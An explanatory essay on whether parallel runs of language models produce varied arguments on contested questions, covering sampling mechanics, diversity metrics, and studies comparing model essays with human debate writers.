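# Whether language models prompted in parallel give different arguments on contested questions

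## What parallel instances share and how their answers can differ

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in small pieces, choosing each piece partly by chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Many people use this variation by putting one question to a model dozens or hundreds of times at once. Each run is a separate instance, without access to the others. Users may want the instances to vote on an answer, stand in for survey respondents, or come up with ideas. When the question is contested, such as whether people can have free will in a universe where earlier events fix all later ones, users usually hope for the range of arguments that different people would give. A hundred instances may provide that range, or they may give one argument in a hundred wordings. Telling these outcomes apart requires some understanding of what the instances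 share and how two answers can differ.

### How a model produces an answer

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example of one step with a vocabulary of only three words. After "The dog chased", the word "cat" has a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099.

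The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes the draw as a lookup. The program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. In the dog example, 0.30 gives "cat" and 0.95 gives "car". The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

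Only the draw is random. The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and under controlled conditions the same text and weights always give the same probabilities. Computers also generate their "random" numbers by a repeatable procedure. Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt and the same stream of random numbers will therefore write identical answers. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that sets up two copies of GPT-2, a small early model, in this way.

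The usual control on the randomness is temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature *T* before it computes the probabilities, so that a token with score *z* receives a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between scores and a high one shrinks them. Hydari and Iqbal give the figures for four candidate tokens:

| Token's score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
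|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, but it never changes the order in which the candidates rank. At a temperature near zero, the program takes the top token each time. Even then, a commercial service may return different answers to the same prompt, because it processes many customers' requests together and the make-up of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. That can swap two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. Not every user can adjust the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers who use these models, among the strongest available, to leave temperature out of their requests, along with two related settings that cut off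 unlikely tokens. Someone who wants more varied answers from these models has to change the prompt.

Each sampled token becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so an early draw can set the direction of the whole answer. An essay on free will that opens with brain scans will probably go on to neuroscience, while one that opens with a courtroom will probably go on to blame and punishment. Hydari and Iqbal warn against concluding that the model wanders at random among lines of reasoning. A standard model does not branch at random inside a single step, and the long reasoning text that many models write before they answer is itself a string of sampled tokens. How often different draws lead to different arguments depends on the probabilities the model learned in training.

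In post-training, a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to behave as an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Anthropic, for example, has rewarded its Claude models for answers that closely matched a list of chosen traits, one of which is to discuss political topics objectively and avoid strong partisan stances.

### One distribution, many draws

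When a hundred instances of one model receive the same prompt, they have the same weights and therefore the same probabilities for the first token. Only their random numbers differ. Each complete answer is a draw from the same probability distribution over all the answers the model could write.

The first answer is quite informative about the second to someone who doesn't know the model's distribution of answers, but it doesn't help someone who does, because the draws are independent given the model. Throws of a loaded die behave the same way, since no throw influences another but all have the same bias.

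Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this kind of independence directly. They used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity, because the error in such an answer is a number that one can take apart. Fifteen openly downloadable models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, with no communication between instances. The researchers split the error of each answer into the model's average error on that question and a remainder peculiar to the run. Between instances in the same team the remainders had correlations of −0.010 to +0.032, which is as close to zero as independent sampling would lead one to expect. The average error, on the other hand, was common to every run of the model on that question. (What this does to the value of a vote among instances is a matter for later.)

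Some teams in the study had received an older version of the prompt and others a revised one. When the researchers ignored this and measured each answer against the question's overall average, teammates' errors correlated at up to 0.65 in one model, because the prompt version a team shared shifted its members' answers in the same direction. So the independence holds only for a given model and exact prompt. These figures come from numerical guesses by fairly small models and should not be applied to philosophical essays, but the mechanism is the same for any text.

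An invented case shows what independent draws from one distribution can and cannot do. A model that receives a question about free will defends argument A with probability 0.70, B with 0.15, C with 0.10 and D with 0.05. The chance that two runs give the same argument is the sum of the squares:

0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.525

Slightly more than half of all pairs agree, and nearly all of those pairs (0.49 of the total) agree on A. In a batch of ten runs, D is missing about 60% of the time, and all four arguments appear in fewer than one batch in five. In a batch of a hundred, there is about a 99.4% chance that all four appear. The expected counts of A, B, C and D are then 70, 15, 10 and 5, and for a thousand runs they are 700, 150, 100 and 50. Extra runs make it more likely that every argument appears, but they don't change the expected proportions. An argument that the model gives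 once in ten thousand runs has only about a 1% chance of appearing even in a batch of a hundred.

A batch can therefore contain four different arguments even if the instances' answers are mostly the same. Researchers who measure diversity need to specify whether they are counting distinct arguments or measuring how similar the answers are overall.

### The levels at which answers can differ

The example assumed that one can tell when two answers give the same argument, which is most of the difficulty with real answers. Wording is the least informative level of comparison, because long answers from separate instances will hardly ever match word for word, whatever they argue. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ strings of only twenty tokens. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked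 models for a metaphor involving time. With ordinary sampling, the models defaulted to comparing time to a river, though their wording varied.

The conclusion, meaning the side an answer takes, is one level above wording. The next level is the main argument, which Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) define in *Argument Collapse* as the overall claim that an essay defends. One of the newspaper debates they studied was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Two essays can both answer yes but have different main arguments. One might argue that marketing and social anxiety drive a pointless pursuit of sterility, and the other that so much sterilizing cuts people off from one another.

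Sub-arguments are the individual reasons, pieces of evidence and qualifications that support a main argument. Of two writers who blame marketing, one might cite the history of soap advertising and the other might tell a story about a neighbor's bathroom. Sub-arguments can lack variety independently of main arguments. Kim and colleagues found that even among essays with the same main argument, models repeated one another's sub-arguments far more than human writers did. Structure, the order of an essay's parts, is another level. Essays on opposite sides may both open with a direct claim, then concede a point and finish with a proposal.

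The remaining level appears only when answers to several questions are compared. People's views tend to be correlated, so someone's opinion on one question helps predict their opinion on another. Suppose two groups of a hundred people each split fifty-fifty on the same two yes-or-no questions. In the first group, the same fifty people say yes to both. In the second, the answers are unrelated, so about twenty-five people hold each of the four combinations. The groups look identical on each question taken separately, but only the first contains two camps. A batch of instances can likewise match the human split on every question without reproducing the correlations between answers.

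Answers can vary at one of these levels without varying much at another. A hundred answers might split evenly between yes and no, with one stock argument on each side, so that the conclusions vary as much as possible but there are only two arguments. Or all hundred might reach the same conclusion through thirty different arguments. Mathematics has clear examples of this second case. One can find that 196 has nine divisors by listing them, or by factoring it into 2² × 7² and multiplying (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). Describing answers as "diverse" or "homogeneous" in a study is therefore not very informative unless the level is named.

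### What makes a question contested

The divisor problem comes from a scheme by Jain and colleagues that sorts tasks by the kind of variety a user would want. The tasks range from questions with one verifiable answer, where variety in the answer is error, to requests for advice or opinions, where a user would want different views. Contested questions mostly lie toward the opinion end, but they are a narrower class than matters of opinion.

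A question is contested, as the term is used here, when informed people disagree about it for reasons. Free will is contested because people who have studied the same literature still reject one another's conclusions and can say why. The number of piano tuners in Chicago is uncertain but not contested, since a good count would end the disagreement. A preference for blue over green doesn't qualify either, because it needs no reasons. A contested question may still have a correct answer, and the people who get it wrong may be informed and reasonable.

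Agreement among instances is easy to interpret when the question is settled. If a hundred instances answer that 196 has nine divisors, the model is reliable on that point, and any instance that disagrees is wrong. When a hundred instances give the same main argument about free will, there are at least two possible explanations. The argument may be the best one available, and the model may be good at finding it. Or training may have made the argument the most probable for reasons that have little to do with its merit, such as its being common and inoffensive. We cannot tell which from the batch alone. Either way, the batch is a poor guide to the state of the debate because it leaves out arguments that informed people hold.

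Developers also have policies on contested questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, discusses subjects on which "reasonable people disagree" and asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It also raises the concern that a system that talks with so many people could cause a "homogenization of views". If parallel instances follow this policy by surveying the same three positions and declining to choose, each answer will include several views, but the answers will barely differ from one another.

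### Two readings of persona output

People most often try to get more varied answers from parallel instances by giving each one a different persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person, such as a philosopher with a given training and specialism. The model computes its scores from text that includes this description, so each persona has its own distribution and the instances no longer all draw from the same one. It remains an open question how far apart these distributions are, and at which level.

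On one reading, the personas are separate reasoners. Training text contains defenders of nearly every position, so describing a particular thinker in the prompt could make the model more likely to give the arguments such a thinker would give. This is compatible with shared weights, because one set of weights can encode many lines of argument. On the rival reading, the personas are one model repeating itself. The description changes vocabulary, examples and tone, which are easy to change, but the instances defend the same positions they would have defended without it.

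In the four-argument model, suppose the plain prompt gives the arguments probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. One persona leaves these unchanged, while a second shifts them to 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. A run of the first persona and a run of the second then give the same argument with probability 0.185, compared with 0.525 for two runs of the first. If the second persona had changed only the style, the probability would have stayed at 0.525. Two runs of the same persona often give different arguments, so a single difference between two personas doesn't show that the persona affects the argument. Showing that requires runs of different personas to differ more often than runs of either persona do among themselves.

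Early evidence is mixed, but more of it points toward repetition. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports that changing only the persona word in a prompt alters the probability of the correct answer. The effect can be tiny, however, and a negatively described student persona lowered that probability by 0.0027 on average. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) finds that when models receive many different personas that ought to lead to different behavior, the differences disappear. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment with coordination games in which using fifty personas in independent runs brought models' choices closer to those of human players. The models still did significantly worse than people when the task was to diverge from the other player.

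These experiments concern test answers, behavior and moves in games, so their findings may not apply to arguments on contested questions. The two readings can also both be right at different levels, since a persona might reverse an essay's conclusion but leave most of its sub-arguments in place.

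## How convergence is measured and what it is compared with

Researchers have to decide which answers are alike before they can tell whether a hundred answers contain many arguments or one. People can do this for a few dozen essays, but experiments with language models produce tens of thousands, so researchers use programs for most of the comparisons. The programs measure different things, and two of them can rank the same batches of answers in opposite orders. To judge whether a score is high or low, researchers also need a baseline set of answers to compare it with. For example, a similarity of 0.8 is high if people answering the same question score 0.4, but not if they also score 0.8.

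### Embedding similarity and clustering

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Developers train such models so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity compares two answers after each has been converted to a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow from the origin. It is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows for (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. For a batch of 50 answers, researchers usually average the similarity over all 1,225 pairs.

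Comparing texts by their embeddings takes little effort, and nobody has to define what counts as the same idea. But an embedding also reflects a text's topic, length, tone and layout. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a pilot test in which embeddings made one model, ERNIE 4.5, look like the clearest outlier in content, when its answers actually stood out for their wordiness and formatting. When every model had to answer in a single word, ERNIE was in the more conventional half.

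An average also doesn't show how similarity varies between pairs of answers in a batch. If pairs with the same idea score 0.9 and pairs with different ideas score 0.7, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 0.8. A batch in which every pair scores 0.8 has the same average.

Clustering is one way to see how answers are grouped, which an average doesn't show. A program sorts the embeddings into groups that lie close together, and researchers count the groups. The count depends heavily on the method and its settings, so a count reported without them is little guide to the number of ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran three standard methods on the same 750 metaphors about time and got 31, 14 and 11 clusters. With one of the methods, raising the minimum cluster size from 5 answers to 50 cut the median number of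 clusters across twelve topics from 32.5 to 4.

### Extracting arguments with a judge model

Cosine similarity and clustering don't separate an essay's argument from the rest of its text, so someone has to read the essay to identify the argument. In large experiments, the reader is usually another language model, known as a judge. Kim and colleagues, who compared newspaper and magazine debates with essays by models, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. It first extracted one main argument and a list of sub-arguments from each essay. It then compared arguments from the same debate two at a time and labeled each pair equivalent, strong overlap, weak overlap or different. The first two labels count as a match.

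The researchers checked both steps by hand. In 30 human essays, all 30 extracted main arguments fit the text, and all 134 sub-arguments appeared in it. Two of the researchers also labeled 100 pairs of main arguments. Their agreement was 0.61 for the four labels and 0.80 for match versus no match, measured by kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with each of them on match versus no match 93% of the time.

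That is good agreement, but even a small error rate matters because a single match makes an argument count as repeated. If a judge wrongly matches 7% of the pairs that are different, an original argument in a group of five, which goes through four comparisons, has about a 25% chance of at least one false match. Such errors lower the score for both people and models. They distort the comparison between the two only if the judge wrongly matches arguments more often for one than for the other.

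### The unique rate

Once every pair has a label, the simplest summary is the share of arguments that have no match. This share tends to fall as a group grows, since every new argument is another possible match for the old ones. To compare groups of different sizes, Kim and colleagues use the unique rate. It is the share of arguments one would expect to have no match after drawing the same number of arguments, *m*, from each group:

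Uₘ(G) = (1/|G|) × Σᵢ [ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1) ]

Here |G| is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of matches that argument *i* has in the group, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction in square brackets is the chance that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches.

For example, a group might contain five arguments, two of which match each other, and be sampled three at a time. A given matching argument appears in C(4, 2) = 6 possible samples. Its match is missing from C(3, 2) = 3 of them, so the argument has a 0.5 chance of being unmatched. The other three arguments are always unmatched, so the unique rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. If the sample is the whole group, the rate is 3/5 = 0.6.

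The unique rate can depend more on sample size than on anything about the model. The hypothetical model described earlier, which gives four arguments with probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, has an expected unique rate of about 19% in a batch of five and 0.03% in a batch of a hundred. For main arguments, Kim and colleagues draw samples of five, or fewer when a debate had fewer human writers.

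### The effective number

The effective number starts from the share of answers that each argument has. One first computes the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of shares is, and then takes its exponential:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

For the four-argument model, the entropy is 0.914 and exp(0.914) is about 2.5, so the model's answers are about as diverse as if it used 2.5 equally common arguments. Four equally common arguments would give 4, and a single argument would give 1.

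The unique rate and the effective number can rank two batches in opposite orders. Suppose one batch of ten answers contains five arguments, each given twice, and another contains one argument given nine times and a second given once. The effective numbers are 5 and 1.4, so the first batch is more varied. If the sample is the whole batch, the first has a unique rate of zero, because every argument appears twice, and the second has a rate of 10%. In samples of five, the rates are 56% and 10%, so both measures rank the first batch as more varied.

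The effective number requires sorting answers into separate categories, which arguments don't always allow, because one argument may overlap strongly with two others that barely overlap with each other. The number also depends on how broad the categories are, and narrower ones make it higher. A value near 2 may mean two equally common arguments or one dominant argument with many rare ones, so readers also need the share of the most common argument.

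### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied embedding similarity on a large scale. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests from a public log of chatbot conversations. More than half are for creative writing. Philosophical questions make up 3.5%, controversial ones 2.5% and value-laden ones 2.3%, so the results are only indirect evidence about contested questions.

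For the main test, the researchers chose 100 of the requests. Three people judged whether each request was open-ended, and a majority said yes for 89% of them. More than 70 models then answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and with the least likely tokens excluded. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

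Answers were only slightly less similar when a request left more room for variety. Requests that at least one human judge thought could have more than twenty reasonable answers had an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest. The exact wording of a request did not explain the similarity either. Answers to the same request had a similarity of 0.821, and answers to paraphrases of it had a similarity of 0.781.

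In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of the 1,250 answers to two dimensions, plotted them, and reported that the answers "form just two primary clusters". Answers in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one to a weaver.

The baseline for the similarity scores was a set of answer pairs drawn at random from the whole collection. All of these pairs had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8.

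### Two clusters or one river

Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the example and the baseline. They used original answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the models, and collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models.

The two-dimensional plot was a poor guide to the metaphors because it kept only 18 to 19% of the variation among the original answers. To avoid embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues then had Claude Fable 5 label each metaphor by what it compared time to. They rechecked 100 new answers and 100 original ones in a separate run without access to the first labels. The two runs agreed on whether a river was present in all 100 new answers and 98 of the original ones.

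A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers. The many less common metaphors included a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original answers, the river's share was higher, at 90.2%, and weaving's was only 3.3%. There was no sizable second cluster.

This corrects the description, but it doesn't make the models look much more original. The effective number of metaphors in the new answers was 6.23, largely because 132 answers, all from five of the 15 models, listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number was 1.86. Two equal clusters would have given 2, so by this measure these answers were slightly less diverse than the original description implied.

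The long tail still matters in practice, because it means that other comparisons are already there at low probability, where more runs or a different prompt can reach them. (How far rewording the prompt helps is a separate question, which Schaeffer and colleagues also tested.)

Time was also an unusually favorable example for showing convergence, because it was the least diverse of twelve topics by within-model similarity. When Claude Fable 5 labeled the main idea of each answer, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. Convergence on one question is therefore a poor guide to convergence on another, and the same caution applies to contested questions.

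### What counts as a high similarity

The objection to the baseline applies to every similarity score in the study, not only those for the metaphors. Random pairs of answers mostly respond to different requests. One may introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 for random pairs. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, whether people or models wrote them, because they are about the same thing.

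A more demanding comparison uses pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified these pairs in two ways. For 50 requests they took answers from different clusters, and the median similarity was 0.723. For 15 requests they took answers that Claude Fable 5 had labeled as expressing different ideas, and the median was 0.703. The starting point for judging convergence is thus about 0.7, not 0.1, and many pairs with different ideas are above even the 0.8 threshold:

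| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by a model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61.2% |

The last row comes from runs with a sampling method intended to increase variety, and the ordinary runs gave figures at least as high. So pairs in general exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do. This gap is evidence that answers repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people's answers would, since any group in which some members think alike will show such a gap.

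The cosine similarity of a single pair of answers is weak evidence of whether they share an idea. When one pair shares an idea and another doesn't, the pair that shares an idea gets the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has the same kind of problem. The count would be 1 if each model's answers were completely distinct from the others', and about 22 if all the models wrote alike, because the 50 would then be a random draw from the 1,250 answers. Eight is between the two, but nobody has worked out what count 25 truly different writers would produce.

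Neither study had a set of human answers for comparison. The river metaphor for time goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a group of people might also favor it heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

In a revised version of October 6, 2026, Jiang and colleagues describe the picture of the metaphors as having two visually prominent regions rather than two clusters. They also call the random pairs a reference point rather than a matched baseline, and argue more cautiously that the remedy has to come from how models are trained. These changes leave little disagreement about the data. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the high within-model similarity on their newer models, with an average of 0.805, and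 don't dispute that one metaphor dominates. The claim of two clusters has failed, and a similarity score above 0.8 doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. Neither dataset is enough to determine whether the models are less varied than people.

### Human answers to the same prompts

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides some of the missing human comparison by giving people and models the same prompts in several languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.657 between answers from different people.

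Those two figures compare one model answering repeatedly with many people answering once each. Comparing different models with different people is a fairer test of whether models as a group are more alike than people. That comparison gives a similar result, with most pairs of models more similar than the human average. But the first comparison is the relevant one for anyone who uses a batch of instances of one model as a substitute for a group of people. The paper defends it on similar grounds, arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model.

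Basque was the only language in which people's answers were closer together than the models'. The results for the other languages answer the objection that no human baseline exists, at least for these prompts, but doubts about cosine similarity itself remain. People's answers tend to vary more in length, spelling and style than a model's, so some of the 0.2 gap may come from those differences rather than from ideas.

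### Counting exact matches

If answers are short enough, a program can compare them letter by letter, without embeddings or judges. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts like "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, with a few gaps, for a total of 78,348 valid answers. After minor tidying, such as merging plurals with singulars, Parikh counted two answers as a match only if they were identical.

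In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of answers were the same word. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

The pattern persisted when Parikh stopped asking for a single word and looked for the first tree in each longer reply, where "oak" again accounted for 95%. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' choices either. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text, but only 4 of 828 answers gave "potato" as the vegetable.

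To score individual models, Parikh uses surprisal, which measures how unlikely a model's answers are given what all the other models said. For each answer *a*, the surprisal is

s(a) = −log₂ [ (count of *a* among the other models' answers + 1) / (N + V) ]

where N is the number of answers from the other models and V is the number of distinct answers. The 1 and the V keep the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. An answer with half the total scores about 1 bit, and each further bit means that the answer is half as likely. If the other models gave 832 answers in a category with 20 distinct words, a word that only the scored model used would get about 9.7 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

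Repeated runs show that a model can be unusual because it consistently gives an uncommon answer or because its answers vary. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while most models said cheddar. Other models scored high because they sampled widely, and several of those moved back toward the common answers when Parikh requested a temperature of zero. Cross-model and within-model convergence therefore need separate measurements.

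Parikh also compared the models with people, using older psychological research in which American students listed members of a category. In 18 of 20 shared categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first responses. The most common answer averaged 69% for models and 36% for students. When listing trees, 31% of the students named oak first. When each model had one vote, as each student did, the effective number of answers in 14 categories was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

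The comparison isn't a matched experiment. The students listed as many items as they could, while the models gave only one, and the students were a narrow group from around 2004. In one of the two exceptions, 66% of the students named the United States as a country and the models almost never did, which shows how much the choice of people can matter. Wording also matters, since "diamond" made up 30% of the answers when the prompt asked for a gemstone and 88% when it asked for a precious stone.

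Exact matching gives strong evidence that convergence is more than an artifact of embeddings. But a one-word answer contains no reasons, and naming a tree isn't a contested question. Exact matching also doesn't work for essays, because their wording almost never matches.

### What a measure of arguments needs

Studies of contested questions need to compare arguments, using a stated rule for when two arguments are the same. People then need to check that rule on the kind of text being studied. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend this kind of check for diversity measures in general. They suggest collecting human judgments about which answers are alike and keeping the automatic score that best matches those judgments. They mention one classifier trained to recognize distinct answers, which picked the right pair 81% of the time when tested against human judgments.

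The 100 pairs that Kim and colleagues labeled by hand are a good start, but they come from public debates, where a rough notion of overlap is often enough. Comparing philosophical arguments requires finer distinctions. For example, two essays might both hold that free will is compatible with determinism, while one says that people act freely when they act on desires they endorse and the other says they act freely when they can respond to reasons. Philosophers treat these positions as rivals, but a judge might label them a strong overlap and count them as a match. The measured diversity would then depend on how finely the judge had been told to distinguish between arguments.

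It also helps if the judge isn't from the same family as the models under test. Kim and colleagues used a Gemini model to compare essays by five models, one of which was also a Gemini model. Models used as judges tend to favor text that resembles their own, though this probably matters less when they label overlap than when they rate quality.

The human answers should respond to the same question as the models' answers, at about the same length and under the same instructions, with one answer per person. It is getting harder to guarantee that humans wrote them, and one solution is to use archived writing. Most of the debates that Kim and colleagues used come from a *New York Times* series that ended in 2018, before chatbots could write a passable essay. However, models may have seen these essays in training.

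Newspaper editors invited the archive's contributors, and an editor who wants a lively debate will probably avoid inviting five people with the same argument. The essays may therefore be more varied than those of five experts chosen at random. This makes them a suitable standard for judging whether a batch of instances covers a debate, but a demanding one for models when the question is whether they are less varied than people.

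A measurement should keep each model's repeated runs separate and report how often each argument appears. For their comparison under ordinary prompting, Kim and colleagues took several essays from each model and selected one representative main argument per model. This is a reasonable way to measure convergence across models, but it discards the arguments that a model gives only occasionally. Someone who runs a hundred instances of one model also needs to know about those arguments. The most useful figures for that purpose are the share of the most common argument, the effective number, and the unique rate at a stated sample size.

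## Which arguments return when a contested question is asked many times

The most direct evidence on contested questions comes from Kim and colleagues, who put published debates to five language models. Most of the debates came from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which several writers answered the same question. The researchers used 195 of these debates, with 1,039 human essays of about 350 words each. In 97 of them, the question has two clear sides, such as whether sports should allow doping. The other 98 are open-ended, such as what makes astrology appealing. A smaller set came from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*, each with a lead essay and commissioned replies. There are 448 replies, of about 1,150 words each.

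The researchers left out questions whose natural answer would change within a year or so, because a model with newer information might answer differently for that reason alone. They also told the models to write as if on the original publication date, without hindsight.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions, all at a temperature of 1.0 and without web search. In the question-only condition, each run received the debate question and wrote one essay. In the diverse-set condition, a single run wrote as many essays as the debate had human writers, with instructions to vary the position, reasons and structure as much as possible. In the assigned-writer condition, each run received one human contributor's main argument, anonymized biography and tone, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective. The diverse sets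 don't come from parallel instances, because the model writes the essays one after another in the same text and can make each one differ from those before it.

### What the figure of 3.4% measures

In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' in the question-only condition. In the *Boston Review* forums, the rates were 78.6% for humans and 18.4% for models, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

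The 3.4% figure measures convergence across models and doesn't show how much any one model's arguments vary from run to run. For a *Times* debate with nine human writers, each model wrote nine separate question-only essays, but only one representative argument per model was compared with those of the other four. Over 195 debates that makes 975 representative arguments, of which no more than about 33 lacked a match among the other four models. GPT's typical argument is therefore nearly always some other model's typical argument too.

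The four-argument model from earlier shows how much the unique rate can change when each model is represented by its most common argument. If five models all had that model's probabilities, A would be the most common argument for each, so the unique rate among the representatives would be zero, compared with about 19% for one ordinary run from each. The rate among representatives would also be zero if every model gave A on every run. If each model always gave a single argument that no other model gave, the rate would be 100%, despite no variety within any model.

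The reduction also makes the comparison with people uneven, because it removes each model's unusual essays while every human essay is kept. For sub-arguments, the study represents each model by the most central essay in its largest group of equivalent essays. Some of the gap between 65.3% and 3.4% must come from comparing individual people with each model's typical output. A fairer test would use one randomly chosen run from each model, and the essays for it already exist. The study gives no within-model unique rate for main arguments in the question-only condition, though its appendices give within-model figures for the other two conditions.

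### The cleanliness debate

Nine people wrote for the *Times* debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table paraphrases some of the main arguments and shows who made them. In the last column, a model counts if any essay in its diverse set made the argument.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Question-only representatives (of 5) | Models with a diverse set (of 5) |
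|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but drop the anxious pursuit of sterility that marketing encourages | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social pressures of the 19th century began the obsession, and advertising keeps it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cultures define hygiene differently and misunderstand one another as a result | 1 | 0 | 1 |
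| Strict order in suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred and not a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant sterilizing cuts people off from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are inconsistent, with different habits in private and in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five representatives concede that basic hygiene matters and then recommend moderation. This is a sensible answer, and two of the nine people gave it. Such overlap is typical of the study, in which 77% of the models' representatives matched at least one human argument in the same debate, but the models mostly repeat one position within the range of human opinion.

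Several of the human writers didn't answer the question as asked. One wrote about where the obsession came from, another about what counts as clean elsewhere, and a third about what ritual washing is for. Some of the human variety therefore comes from changing the subject slightly, which the models were discouraged from doing because every prompt included an instruction to engage directly with the specific issue. The *Times* may not have held its contributors to that. A looser prompt might have narrowed the gap somewhat, but the instruction alone probably doesn't explain why five models gave the same qualified yes.

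The results were even more uniform in a debate about Silicon Valley's growing influence in Washington. All five representatives began with the word "While" and named the same benefit (more modern and competent government services) and the same drawback (a threat to democratic accountability).

### Sets of deliberately different essays

An explicit request for variety made a large difference. Kim and colleagues measured how many of the main arguments in a model's diverse set had no match elsewhere in that set, and compared the result with the whole group of human writers in each debate. (The human rate is 61.9% here, slightly below 65.3%, because the groups are larger than the samples of at most five used before.)

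| Group | Unique main arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT | 45.0% |
| MiniMax | 53.2% |
| Claude | 58.5% |
| Human writers | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek | 62.6% |
| Gemini | 82.4% |

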